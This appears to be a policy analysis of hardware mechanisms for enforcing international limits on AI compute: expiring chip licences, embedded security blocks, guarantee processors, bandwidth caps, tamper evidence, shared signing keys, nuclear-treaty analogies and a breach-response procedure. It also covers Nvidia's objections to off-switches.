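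Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a minimal version that would run in the firmware of existing chips. Each licence contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. The process has four steps:

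1. When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence carries its own identity number, a licence number higher than any it has used before, and a genuine signature.
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no computing.
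4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and goes back to the first step.

The identity number stops an owner from unlocking thousands of chips with one licence, and the record of used numbers stops them from using a licence twice. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last just under seven days at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles per second.

Clock cycles measure how long a chip runs, not how much it calculates. Petrie chose them because the aim was only to switch chips on or off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes that a national regulator or a treaty body set a quota in FLOP. A chip that used up its quota would stop or slow down severely. Enforcing the quota would require trustworthy counters on the chip, which do not exist yet. A quota for each chip would also not limit the size of a model, since a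 developer could combine the quotas of many chips.

The regulator would have to decide how long licences last. If it discovered a violation just after renewing the example cluster's licences for 30 days, the operator could still reach 10^25 FLOP before they expired. With seven-day licences, the operator could reach only about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Shorter licences would need renewing more often, although owners could automate most of the work.

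A chip in Petrie's design loses the rest of its current allowance when the power goes off. This would hinder smugglers, but honest owners would also lose part of a licence at every power cut or repair. Smugglers could still use any spare licences stored with the chip. Petrie therefore suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators demand signed proof that the chip has used its earlier ones.

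### Thousands of locks on one chip

The firmware version depends on a few security features that chips already have. Petrie accepts that someone with physical access and expensive equipment might defeat these features, though probably not reliably on thousands of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes spreading the licence check across the chip in thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would control a simple but necessary operation, such as an addition or the routing of data. If some blocks stayed locked, the chip's results would be wrong.

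Each block generates a random number and sends it out as a request. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so the block does not need to keep a record of old licences. The block checks the signature and adds the permitted work to its allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

Nearly all of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. This takes about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, or 36,000 transistors, so Petrie puts the whole block below 40,000. For an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the overhead of 10,000 blocks is at most:

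10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10^8 transistors

(4 × 10^8) ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 0.5%

The blocks would therefore take up very little of the chip, but they could cause other problems. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout, and that a faulty block could stop a legitimate owner's work. The chip would also have to send out the blocks' requests, which Petrie estimates at about 10 kilobytes of data. This could worry the operators of isolated data centres, because any outgoing channel might carry secrets. At 16 bytes per request, that estimate fits a chip with several hundred blocks, whereas 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes.

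An attacker normally has to succeed only once to defeat a computer system's defences. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this advantage, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits next to them, and then repeat this on every other chip. The argument is persuasive for physical attacks but weaker for design mistakes, which every copy of a block would share. Petrie would reduce that risk by putting several kinds of block on each chip, some with different cryptography and some with none. Another weakness, according to Ansari, is that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single protective boundary around them.

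### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

A basic licence either lets a chip run or stops it, whereas a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) could allow some kinds of work and block others. In the design described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, general-purpose "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can read, encrypt or block it. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can also exchange signed messages, so thousands of them could jointly work out how much compute a training run had used.

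The guarantee processor could help the owner prove what the chip had done, and it could also enforce rules. These might limit the compute used to train a model, or require tests during training and stop the run if the model scored too high on a dangerous capability. The processor could encrypt a model's weights so that they worked only inside other approved enclosures. It could also block the chip unless the chip proved that it was near a trusted server.

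Rules of this kind work only if forbidden computations differ technically from permitted ones. A model that searches software for flaws does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

The rules would also have to change as AI developed. The guarantee processor could, for example, require a signed update every three months and block the chip if the owner did not install it. Owners might fear that the updates would become more and more restrictive. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests two safeguards. The processor could accept only updates signed by a minimum number of authorised parties, and owners could keep a permanent right to return to a basic set of rules, such as a maximum cluster size. The second safeguard would weaken an accord, because owners could escape any later rule by returning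 to the basic set.

Nobody has yet established how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip down, and Ansari says the published literature has not addressed the question. A slowdown would matter a great deal in training, where chips constantly exchange results, because even a short delay would recur throughout the run. If the delay cut the example cluster's utilisation from 40% to 36%, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 32 days instead of 29. The owner would need about 11% more chips to finish in 29 days.

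Developers might not accept the added cost. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) roughly guess that an increase of 1% to 2% would be tolerable in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if there were high-level support. For a chip that costs $40,000 including its share of the server, 5% is $2,000, which would have to cover the enclosure, the second processor, the additional electricity and any lost speed.

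The enclosure also has to let heat out, and owners need a way to deal with faulty parts inside it. False alarms would be expensive if the enclosure destroyed the chip whenever it detected tampering. With one false alarm a year for every 1,000 chips, the owners of a million chips would lose $40 million of hardware annually. That is only 0.1% of the million chips' value, but each loss could also interrupt a training run.

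### Limits on links between chips

A cap on communication between chips would restrict large training runs without anyone inspecting the work. CNAS calls this "bandwidth bottlenecking". Chips could exchange data at full speed within a group of a fixed size, but only slowly with chips outside it. Scher and Thiergart proposed that inspectors check the data centre's network for such a limit, whereas here the hardware would enforce it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests encrypted connections as one way to enforce the limit, by restricting how many chips could join a cluster.

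An example with assumed figures shows the effect. A developer has many groups of 128 chips, and each group has a connection to the outside that carries 1 gigabyte per second. Each group trains its own copy of a model with 500 billion weights, and the groups regularly exchange updates to keep the copies the same. At two bytes per weight, a full set of updates is 1,000 gigabytes:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per second = 1,000 seconds

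Each exchange would therefore take at least 17 minutes, and a training run with 100,000 exchanges would spend more than three years on communication alone. The same connection would hardly slow answers to users' questions. A 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so the connection could carry more than 150,000 of them every second.

A single group could also run smaller training jobs at full speed. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 128 H100s would take about 23 days to reach 10^23 FLOP and more than six years to reach 10^25. A university could train a modest model or adapt an existing one, but a frontier run would be impractical.

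Developers would adapt to a strict limit on group size, however, as DeepSeek did to the American export rule of October 2022 when it trained R1 on chips that Nvidia had slowed to comply. The limit would be much more severe than that rule, but if the groups in the example exchanged updates only once every 100 steps, communication would take less than 12 days instead of three years. The resulting model might be worse, but developers have a strong incentive to improve such methods. The limit could also slow training less when it consists largely of generating answers, because groups can generate them separately.

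CNAS proposes that exporters be able to adjust the limits after a sale, so that policy could keep up with new methods. A chip could then become less useful after a buyer already owned it. The limits could also hinder some scientific simulations, which need fast connections between many chips, and a cloud company could not combine its capped groups to serve one large customer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* adds that a limit would have to accommodate the many ways developers arrange their networks.

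Members would have little reason to accept such a cap on clusters they wanted to use for frontier training under common rules. It would better suit exports to customers who only needed to run finished models. A member could then sell to these customers with less fear that they would combine the chips into a training cluster.

### Existing chips and new designs

Designers could add some limits fairly quickly to chips that are already in data centres, but the better-protected versions would take longer because they require new hardware.

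| Design | Could owners add it to existing chips? | Main advantage | Main weakness | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence in firmware | Yes, if the chips have suitable security features | Quick to introduce | Relies on existing protection against physical attack | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a sturdier version, 12 to deployment at best |
| Embedded security blocks | No | Thousands of separate checks | Requires a new chip design | 2 to 4 years for hardware-based licensing |
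| FlexHEG as an added component | Possibly | Less dependence on the chip's designer | Easier to separate from the AI chip | No firm estimate |
| FlexHEG built into the chip | No | Best access to data and best security | Harder for outsiders to audit | 1 to 4 years to change all leading designs |

The H100 may already have most of what a firmware licence needs. According to Nvidia documentation cited by Petrie, the chip checks that its firmware is genuine and prevents older versions from being reinstalled. It is unclear whether the chip has enough secure memory left to record used licences. Governments could require owners to install the new firmware, or give favourable treatment on future chip purchases only to those who do. Either way, governments would need the manufacturer's cooperation, because the chip accepts only firmware the manufacturer has signed.

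An added FlexHEG component could reduce this dependence. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the cluster, the most promising candidate. Another company might be able to build a replacement card with a guarantee processor. The card would control the data going in and out, so members would not have to trust the inner workings of Nvidia's chip. But an owner might find the card easier to disconnect, so it would need its own secure enclosure or one shared with the chip.

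Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would make it harder to bypass, but would also hide it among billions of other transistors, where outside experts could not easily examine it. Petrie and Aarne suggest confining the processor to a separate block with a published design.

Aarne and colleagues estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, so work begun in January 2027 would finish between mid-2028 and early 2031. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but that now looks unachievable for any version that needs a new AI chip.

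Very little of this exists so far. In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a FlexHEG proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, with the AI processor making up most of the cost. They did not intend it to meet their full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. In April 2026 Ansari still cited an assessment in which Barnett and colleagues found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. There has been no public sign since then of a data-centre chip with embedded off-switches or a complete FlexHEG.

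According to CNAS, some chip companies already offer "operating licenses" that allow them to deactivate certain features remotely. Petrie thought a firmware licence would probably be simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some products in 2021, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. Petrie made the 12-month estimate in April 2024, but no chipmaker is known to have released such a licence for AI chips. The estimate may have been optimistic, since Petrie had no access to the details of Nvidia's designs. Chipmakers have also had little reason to try, because no law requires a licence and their customers have not asked for one.

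### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

Hardware is tamper-evident if interference leaves traces that an inspector can find. Tamper-proof hardware would prevent all interference, but this is more a goal than something existing products achieve. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* lists protection against well-resourced physical attackers among the problems researchers still have to solve.

How much protection against tampering the hardware needs depends partly on its purpose. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for reports about past work. An inspector who found a broken seal would disregard that chip's reports and start an investigation. But a limit on future work would fail as soon as the owner removed it, even if the tampering left clear traces. For limits, they want the enclosure to permanently disable the chip when someone tampers with it, before the attacker gains control.

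Ansari argues that tamper evidence, modelled on the IAEA's nuclear checks, should be the general standard. The argument is most convincing for commercial companies. A company cheating on a large scale would have to open thousands of enclosures without inspectors noticing. If it opened 1% of its enclosures, inspectors who checked a few hundred at random would probably find one that had been opened. The company would also have customers, staff and property within a government's reach. Operators could fit seals, locks and cameras to existing servers, so treaty members would not have to wait for new chips.

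Tamper evidence does much less against a criminal group or a secret private project, because neither would let an inspector see the broken seals. Petrie designed the embedded blocks mainly against this kind of opponent, for example a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. At $40,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $400 million, leaving $600 million for the attack. To be of much use against such an opponent, a chip would have to resist the attack or stop working without a licence.

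A state could turn inspectors away and open the enclosures in its own laboratories. It might eventually defeat any protection, so requiring hardware to be tamper-proof against states could delay an accord indefinitely. With tamper-evident hardware, a state could not cheat for long while inspectors had access, and refusing to admit them would alert the other members. Those members could then stop selling it chips, although it could keep using the ones it had.

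That warning may be enough for allies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that if the main states trust each other sufficiently, inspections and other simple methods could make FlexHEG entirely unnecessary. Members could therefore rely on tamper-evident equipment at home and use licences with stronger physical protection only for chips they sell to riskier destinations.

### The off-switch as a security risk

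Nvidia objects that an off-switch would be dangerous. In August 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the company about possible tracking functions in its H20 chips, it denied that its products contained kill switches, backdoors or spyware. It also warned that mechanisms for tracking or disabling chips would invite hackers and erode trust in American technology, according to Today's General Counsel's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusation of Hidden Controls* (2025). Nvidia had a commercial interest in reassuring its Chinese customers, but the danger is real, because hospitals, banks and governments increasingly depend on these chips, and whoever took control of an off-switch could stop many chips at once.

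Hardware can restrict what a device does without giving officials access to the owner's data. Apple's Secure Enclave, a module in iPhones and MacBooks, blocks unauthorised software while protecting the user's privacy. CNAS contrasts it with the US National Security Agency's failed Clipper chip, which was supposed to improve security but had a built-in back door that let officials reach private data.

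The riskiest design would be a chip that obeyed a remote command to shut down, because a hacker who could send that command could shut down every such chip at once. Expiring licences need no such command. A hacker who disabled the licensing service could prevent renewals, but chips already running would continue until their allowances ran out. If licences lasted several days, officials would have time to restore the service or deliver licences by satellite or on storage devices. The FlexHEG design separates the circuit that responds to tampering from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the circuit remotely.

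Some designs also reduce the risk of spying. In the main version of the embedded blocks, the chip stores only a public key, so an attacker who took it apart would find no secret that could be used to forge licences. Petrie and colleagues would publish FlexHEG's hardware design and software for outsiders to examine. Owners could compile each update themselves from the published code. The device could not send information to anyone without the owner's permission, and it could work in a data centre with no outside connection.

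No design can eliminate the risk to the signing keys. A thief who copied them could produce licences for any chip, so the limits would stop working. If an attacker destroyed every copy, no one could issue new licences, and all the chips would eventually stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping backups in different places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to use the keys. However, extra backups give thieves more targets even as they protect against destruction, and a party whose cooperation is required may be able to block a renewal.

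Shorter licences would also leave less time to recover from a failure. A seven-day licence limits what a rogue cluster can do, but a hospital would have at most a week before its chips stopped. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* mentions a milder option, in which a chip with an expired licence keeps running at reduced capacity. That could keep essential services going, though it would let a rogue operator continue at a slower pace.

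CNAS points out that regular licence renewal would force owners to install updates that fix newly discovered weaknesses. But attackers who obtained enough signatures could use the same process to deliver harmful code to every chip. Publishing each update's code would help experts find the problem, provided they looked before owners installed the update.

Nvidia's objection is therefore very strong against a remote kill switch and weaker, but not negligible, against a licence that expires. Better engineering would not stop a legitimate authority from withholding licences for political reasons. An ally whose hospitals and companies ran on licensed chips would have to consider whether the authority might do so in a trade dispute.

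### Foster's proposal for operating licences

The US Congress may soon debate operating licences. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist and chip designer, has pursued the idea since at least May 2025. Reuters reported then that he was planning a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. The Chip Security Act covers only tracking.

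Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). Infobae adds that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Nvidia reportedly told Foster in private that the tracking measures in the Chip Security Act are feasible, but this is not evidence that the company could also build secure operating licences.

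The published descriptions leave open the most important technical choice, which is whether a chip would check its licence only at start-up or have an allowance that runs out and needs regular renewal. With only a start-up check, an operator could keep the chip running for as long as the power stayed on. The bill's reach is also unclear. The 2025 plan was tied to export controls, so it would not have covered chips that American companies bought and used at home, including most of the clusters that train frontier models.

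An American licensing law could greatly affect allies even without a treaty. If it applied to exported chips and the US government issued the licences, a data centre in Japan or the Netherlands would need regular American approval to keep its Nvidia chips running.

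## Who would set the rules, hold the keys and punish breaches

A data centre whose chips need regularly renewed licences would depend on whoever held the key that signs them. The key holder could stop the chips by letting the licences expire. Members of an accord would have to decide who may write the rules for the chips, who may apply them, and how other members could resist an abuse. The members would be unequal partners. American companies design and own most AI chips, but they cannot make them without suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

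Members would sign both licences, which keep a chip working for a limited time, and rule changes, which alter what every chip will accept. If members refused to sign a rule change, the old rules would stay in force, but if they refused to sign new licences, the chips would stop working once their current ones expired. A veto over licences is therefore far more dangerous than a veto over rule changes, and members would be unwise to give both vetoes to the same governments on the same terms.

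### Four ways to hold the keys

The United States could hold the only key. This would be quick to set up and close to current practice. Nvidia's location checks on some foreign cloud companies will serve US government audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. But it would leave allies exposed to every change in US policy. The AI Overwatch Act would give lawmakers more say over an administration's changes to export controls, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. That might make US policy steadier, but allies would still have no vote.

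Each state could instead license the chips on its own territory. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe such licences in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, with the local government signing one for each device. No foreign government could then disable the chips that an ally's hospitals rely on by refusing a licence. But a government could keep licensing a national champion that broke the common rules, or report chips as lost and move them to a secret site. Aarne and Petrie suggest that refusing licences to lost chips could restore confidence. This would work only if other members could be sure that the government was not secretly signing licences for them.

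A joint body could hold one key for all members. It could act quickly and would need only one secure site. But the host country's courts or police might be able to seize the key, and a thief would need to breach only that site.

With a threshold signature, members would split the signing power into shares. A set number of holders would have to cooperate to produce a valid signature, and nobody would ever hold the whole key. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, propose a similar quorum for changing the rules on chips. The cryptography exists, but its use to control AI chips is undeveloped. Ansari rates such multiparty control as speculative and finds no detailed design for sharing the power to disable chips among several jurisdictions.

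| Key holder | Who could stop an ally's chips | Who could change the rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | The US government | The US government | Allies depend on American policy |
| Each state for its own chips | That state's government | Each state, for its own chips | Governments can favour their own companies |
| Joint body | The body, or whoever seizes its key | The body, on its members' instructions | One target in one host country |
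| Threshold signature | Enough members refusing to sign | Enough members signing | Deadlock or collusion |

These arrangements would mean little if the chipmaker could bypass them. Nvidia's chips already accept firmware that Nvidia has signed, so an American government might order the company to issue an update that made the chips ignore the members' licences. Chips under the accord would have to reject any update not signed by both Nvidia and the members.

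Members would also need reasons to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie expect that an international review could find many hidden weaknesses if designers had to justify each choice. They mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. For groups of states that deeply distrust each other, Aarne and Petrie suggest two guarantee processors, one from each side, whose outputs must match. In their illustration, this raises the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, or from $2,000 to $4,000 at the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier. Allies probably wouldn't need the second processor if they could inspect the first.

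### A vote among nine members

Suppose that nine members each hold one share, and that any five can sign. For *n* shares and a threshold of *k*:

shares needed to force a change = k

shares needed to block a change = n − k + 1

Five members can therefore force a change on the other four, and blocking a change also takes five (9 − 5 + 1). Aarne and Petrie give the number needed to block as n − k, which is one too few, because if four members refuse, the other five can still sign.

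| Signatures required, out of nine | Members needed to force a change | Members needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

The signing threshold also determines how many key shares can be stolen or lost safely. Under a 5-of-9 rule, a thief with four shares could not sign anything, and the members could still sign if those four were lost. Raising the threshold to seven would give more protection against theft, but losing three shares would then leave the members unable to sign.

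The United States would probably reject an equal vote, because it would let any five allies restrict its companies. Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to seek a veto for this reason. Members could give the United States a veto by assigning it three of nine shares, assigning six allies one each, and requiring seven signatures for a rule change. Any change would then need the United States and at least four of the six allies, so any three allies together could also block it.

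If the same rule applied to licences, the United States could stop every chip in the accord by refusing to sign. Licences should therefore have a lower threshold. If a licence needed three signatures, the holders of seven shares would have to refuse in order to stop an ally's chips. The United States has three shares, so it would have to persuade four of the six allies to refuse as well. An ally in a dispute with Washington could keep its chips running with the help of two other allies. But three allies could also keep licensing the chips of a company that broke the rules. The United States could always license its own chips without help.

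Aarne and Petrie consider going further and letting chips run on a licence from any one of several major states. The chips would then stop working only if all of those states refused. This would help against smugglers, whom no government wants to license, but it could not restrain a state in the group.

Members would also have to avoid a deadlock when a set of rules expired. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every approving state must sign each new set. If the states cannot agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the old set so that the chips do not lock. Some states could abuse this by approving a stricter update in public while secretly signing an extension of the old one for use in their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest making each signing device number everything it signs, so that it cannot approve two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

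### What the hardware would bind members to

An accord could use chips to produce evidence, to enforce fixed rules, or to give an authority power over particular users.

In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, chips only prove that their owners have followed the rules. A member that stopped providing proof would face retaliation, which might include other members abandoning the rules. In a ruleset-based agreement, chips block forbidden work, such as training above a compute threshold without a safety test. Discretionary enforcement can supplement either type, for instance by letting a government deny a licence to a particular cluster.

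Fixed rules are harder to abandon than a verification-based agreement. A government that left would still have restrictions on its existing chips, so it would have to make or obtain unrestricted ones. Under a verification-based agreement, it could ignore the rules the same day, but so could everyone else. Fixed rules also carry a danger that verification avoids, because a state that found a way to disable the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign any repair and leave its rivals bound.

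Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers to compare the two types. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe a value of 0. Neither side gains by cheating as long as:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × cheater's chance of winning < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5, compared with 1 for complying, and that an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning exceeds about 74%. If members detect cheating quickly, that chance might be near 50%, which makes cheating worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.68. If a secret way around fixed rules raised the chance to 80%, cheating would be worth 1.08, more than complying. They conclude that verification is probably more stable, unless a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of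 breaking the rules.

The result depends heavily on the assumed values. If winning is worth 2, cheating is the better choice at any chance above 56%. The model also fits allies poorly, since the Netherlands is not trying to win a race against the United States. An ally is more likely to cheat by protecting a favoured company, and more likely to leave because it fears a cut-off. Both considerations favour an accord that uses chips mainly to provide evidence at home, with licences for exports to places where smuggling is likely.

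Aarne and Petrie also consider what weaker states could demand from stronger ones. A balance-of-power guarantee would prevent any state from getting far ahead. Members could cap each country's training compute or total computing capacity, give each other a veto over new training runs, or move all frontier development into a joint project. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader keep its lead if it promised not to threaten others, for example by not developing technology that would undermine their nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie admit both ideas are radical and speculative. They expect leading states to prefer the sovereignty guarantee, and weaker states to press for the balance-of-power guarantee while they still have bargaining power.

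Among allies, the United States would be the leading state. Its partners have more reason to fear losing access to American models than to fear an American attack, so one of Aarne and Petrie's options would suit them especially well. The developer would place an encrypted copy of a model on another state's chips. That state could use the copy privately but could not extract the weights, and the developer could not take the copy back. A member with such a copy would be in a much stronger position in a dispute if it could also keep the chips licensed.

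### What nuclear institutions offer

Three nuclear institutions divide these powers in different ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear activities worldwide. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has its own inspectors in the European Union. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates the export rules of countries that sell nuclear goods.

| Institution | Right to inspect | Who decides | Sanction |
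|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Declared sites, with wider access in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol | A 35-member board, by majority on questions of compliance | Loss of assistance or membership rights, and a report to the UN Security Council |
| Euratom | Access at all times to places, data and people that handle the material, with a court order if an operator refuses | The European Commission | A warning, loss of benefits, temporary outside management, or withdrawal of nuclear material |
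| Nuclear Suppliers Group | None of its own; it relies on IAEA safeguards | All members by consensus | Members may stop supplying a buyer; no formal penalty for a member |

Euratom is the best model for enforcement among allies. It can act against a company without first accusing the company's government, and the Euratom Treaty provides penalties that are harsher than a warning but milder than a complete loss of supply. But its members already share a court and a large body of law, while the United States, Japan and the UAE do not.

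The Nuclear Suppliers Group is closer to what chip suppliers could set up quickly. An equivalent for chips would have fewer sellers to coordinate. Each of the dual-use goods the group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to Belfield, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The consensus requirement would still let a single government block action.

The nuclear comparison fails in several respects. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so sensors can detect them at a border, while a chip gives off nothing unusual. Inspectors can measure how far someone has enriched uranium, but as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out, a computation leaves no physical trace. Thieves can also copy a finished model's weights, which is impossible with plutonium.

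Inspections would also be difficult to schedule. Nuclear inspectors can plan visits around a state's breakout time, which is how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that nobody can predict AI capabilities in this way. Inspectors could estimate when a cluster might reach a compute threshold, but not when a model would become dangerous. The example cluster of 10,000 chips, running at 40% utilisation, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

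Nuclear enforcement is also slow. An Iranian opposition group revealed the secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, but the IAEA's board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, three and a half years later. If the compute used for leading models doubled every six months, it would grow 128-fold in that time.

### From an alarm to restored access

A faster procedure could borrow from each of these institutions and from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Suppose a cloud company in a member state says it uses its 10,000 chips only to run finished models, but readings from power sensors suggest that it is training a model. The procedure could have seven steps, with time limits that the members would set.

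1. **Alarm.** The accord's inspectorate asks the company and its government for an explanation within two days. An alarm could also come from an intelligence agency that will not reveal its source. Such a tip should be enough to start an inspection but never enough to justify a penalty.
2. **Holding measure.** The company receives licences for one day at a time. If members later refuse to renew them, a hidden training run can advance by only about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation.
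3. **Inspection.** Inspectors arrive within a week and compare the job records, the chips and the sensor readings. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. The same rule here would prevent a few friendly governments from protecting the company.
4. **Finding.** By the end of the second week, the inspectorate states whether it found a false alarm, an honest mistake, a breach by the company, or a breach that the government helped to conceal. Members vote on any breach, and the accused state does not take part. Under a 5-of-9 rule, five of the other eight would have to agree.
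5. **Penalty.** The company corrects a minor breach and pays for extra inspections. For a serious one, its government fines it and members stop selling it chips. Only a large or repeated breach leads to restrictions on chips that it already has. Penalties against the state itself require proof that the government took part.
6. **Appeal.** Judges from uninvolved members review the evidence. Under the Euratom Treaty, an appeal normally suspends the penalty until the court decides. In this case it could suspend a fine, but not a temporary limit on training, or the company could finish the run while it waited.
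7. **Restored access.** The company regains normal licences on a fixed date if it has met its conditions. Members would have to vote to prolong the restriction, so inaction would end the penalty.

At 40% utilisation, the example cluster could perform about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP in those first two weeks. Members could therefore reach a finding before the training run crossed the European threshold, but only if the sensors detected the run when it began.

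Restrictions on existing chips need not shut them down. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. The example cluster would have the capacity of 100 chips and need about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. But that speed would also be almost useless to a hospital that depended on the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest small clusters could always keep a basic right to compute. Members could also let a hospital keep running models they had already approved.

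Wrongly shutting down the 10,000 chips would waste about $270,000 of hardware a day, not counting lost customers, assuming the chips cost about $400 million and last four years. The accord would need a fund to compensate companies after a false alarm, or governments would hesitate to approve any shutdown.

The procedure would work much better against a company in a small member state than against one in the United States. Allies could publish a finding against an American developer, but under the voting rule above they could not cut off its chip supply. The Netherlands could withhold machines, or South Korea memory, but either move would seriously harm the country's own companies and allies waiting for American chips. More realistically, allies would stop following the rules that the United States had broken, which would penalise the American government only if it valued those rules.

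### Exemptions, withdrawal and legal form

Armed forces and intelligence agencies would almost certainly demand exemptions. The Euratom Treaty excludes nuclear material for defence purposes, and standard IAEA agreements let a state remove material from inspection for permitted military uses such as submarine fuel. Under the IAEA agreements, the state must still tell the agency the total amount removed. Members of a chip treaty could similarly declare how many chips were exempt without saying where they were.

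A limit on exempt chips set as a percentage would be far too generous. The five largest American owners hold about 71% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. If the United States could exempt chips equal to 5% of that share, it could keep about 710,000 outside the rules, enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in roughly four days. With an absolute limit of 10,000 chips, that would take about 290 days.

Members would have little way of knowing what exempt chips were used for. Aarne and Petrie propose that a military data centre could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only short, verifiable statements that it had complied. That would require chips that other members trusted, so the first version of an accord would probably have to allow secrecy and focus on keeping commercial work out of exempt sites.

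A member would also need to know what would happen to its chips if it left. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal after three months' notice. If an accord had the same notice period but chips ran on seven-day licences, the other members could cut off a departing state's chips within a week, unless they had promised to keep renewing the licences until the notice period ended. After the state left, they could let its small clusters run and stop licensing its large ones. This would discourage states from joining to collect chips and then leaving, but it would also make some governments reluctant to join.

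American withdrawal would be a greater danger. If the United States held three of nine shares and rule changes needed seven, the other six members could not change the rules without it. They could still renew their licences if renewal needed only three shares. They would also need a procedure for transferring the American shares to other members, and the chips would have to support that procedure from the start.

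A treaty would give these promises the most legal force, and it could require members to pass the inspection laws that most of them now lack. But in the United States it would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and it still might not last. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice, without a vote in Congress. Countries could agree more quickly on a political commitment like the Pax Silica declarations, but they could also ignore it more easily.

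The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering. Its members put these standards into national law and review each other's performance without a formal treaty. Ansari reports that Heim and colleagues have suggested it as a model for overseeing compute. Allies could begin this way with customer checks and reports on large clusters. They should not share control over licences without a binding agreement, because a government that had made only a political promise could stop signing licences at any time.

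### The case against shared control

Ansari regards the power to disable chips remotely as more a political problem than a technical one, because many states would not accept the leverage it would give its holder. Countries that import chips already worry about "AI protectionism" and American dominance. Sharing the keys would partly address this objection by protecting the chips an ally already had. But the United States could still refuse to sell the ally new ones, and American export law would still apply to repairs and replacements. An ally could therefore have an equal vote on the rules and still depend on the United States for new chips.

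Nvidia rejects any built-in off-switch. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), it compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The company points out that its GPUs run medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and that researchers found serious flaws in the US government's Clipper chip of 1993. It accepts monitoring software if the customer knows about it and consents.

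The parking-brake comparison is a strong argument against a switch that one government controls, but a weaker one against published rules that several governments must sign and that apply only to data-centre chips. Such rules would not affect the scanner or the radar, which is why Aarne and Petrie would limit enforcement to specialised AI chips. Nvidia has also become more flexible about consent, though not in ways that amount to support for an off-switch. It is making its location software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, and The Standard reports that it signalled openness to government limits on exports to American adversaries.

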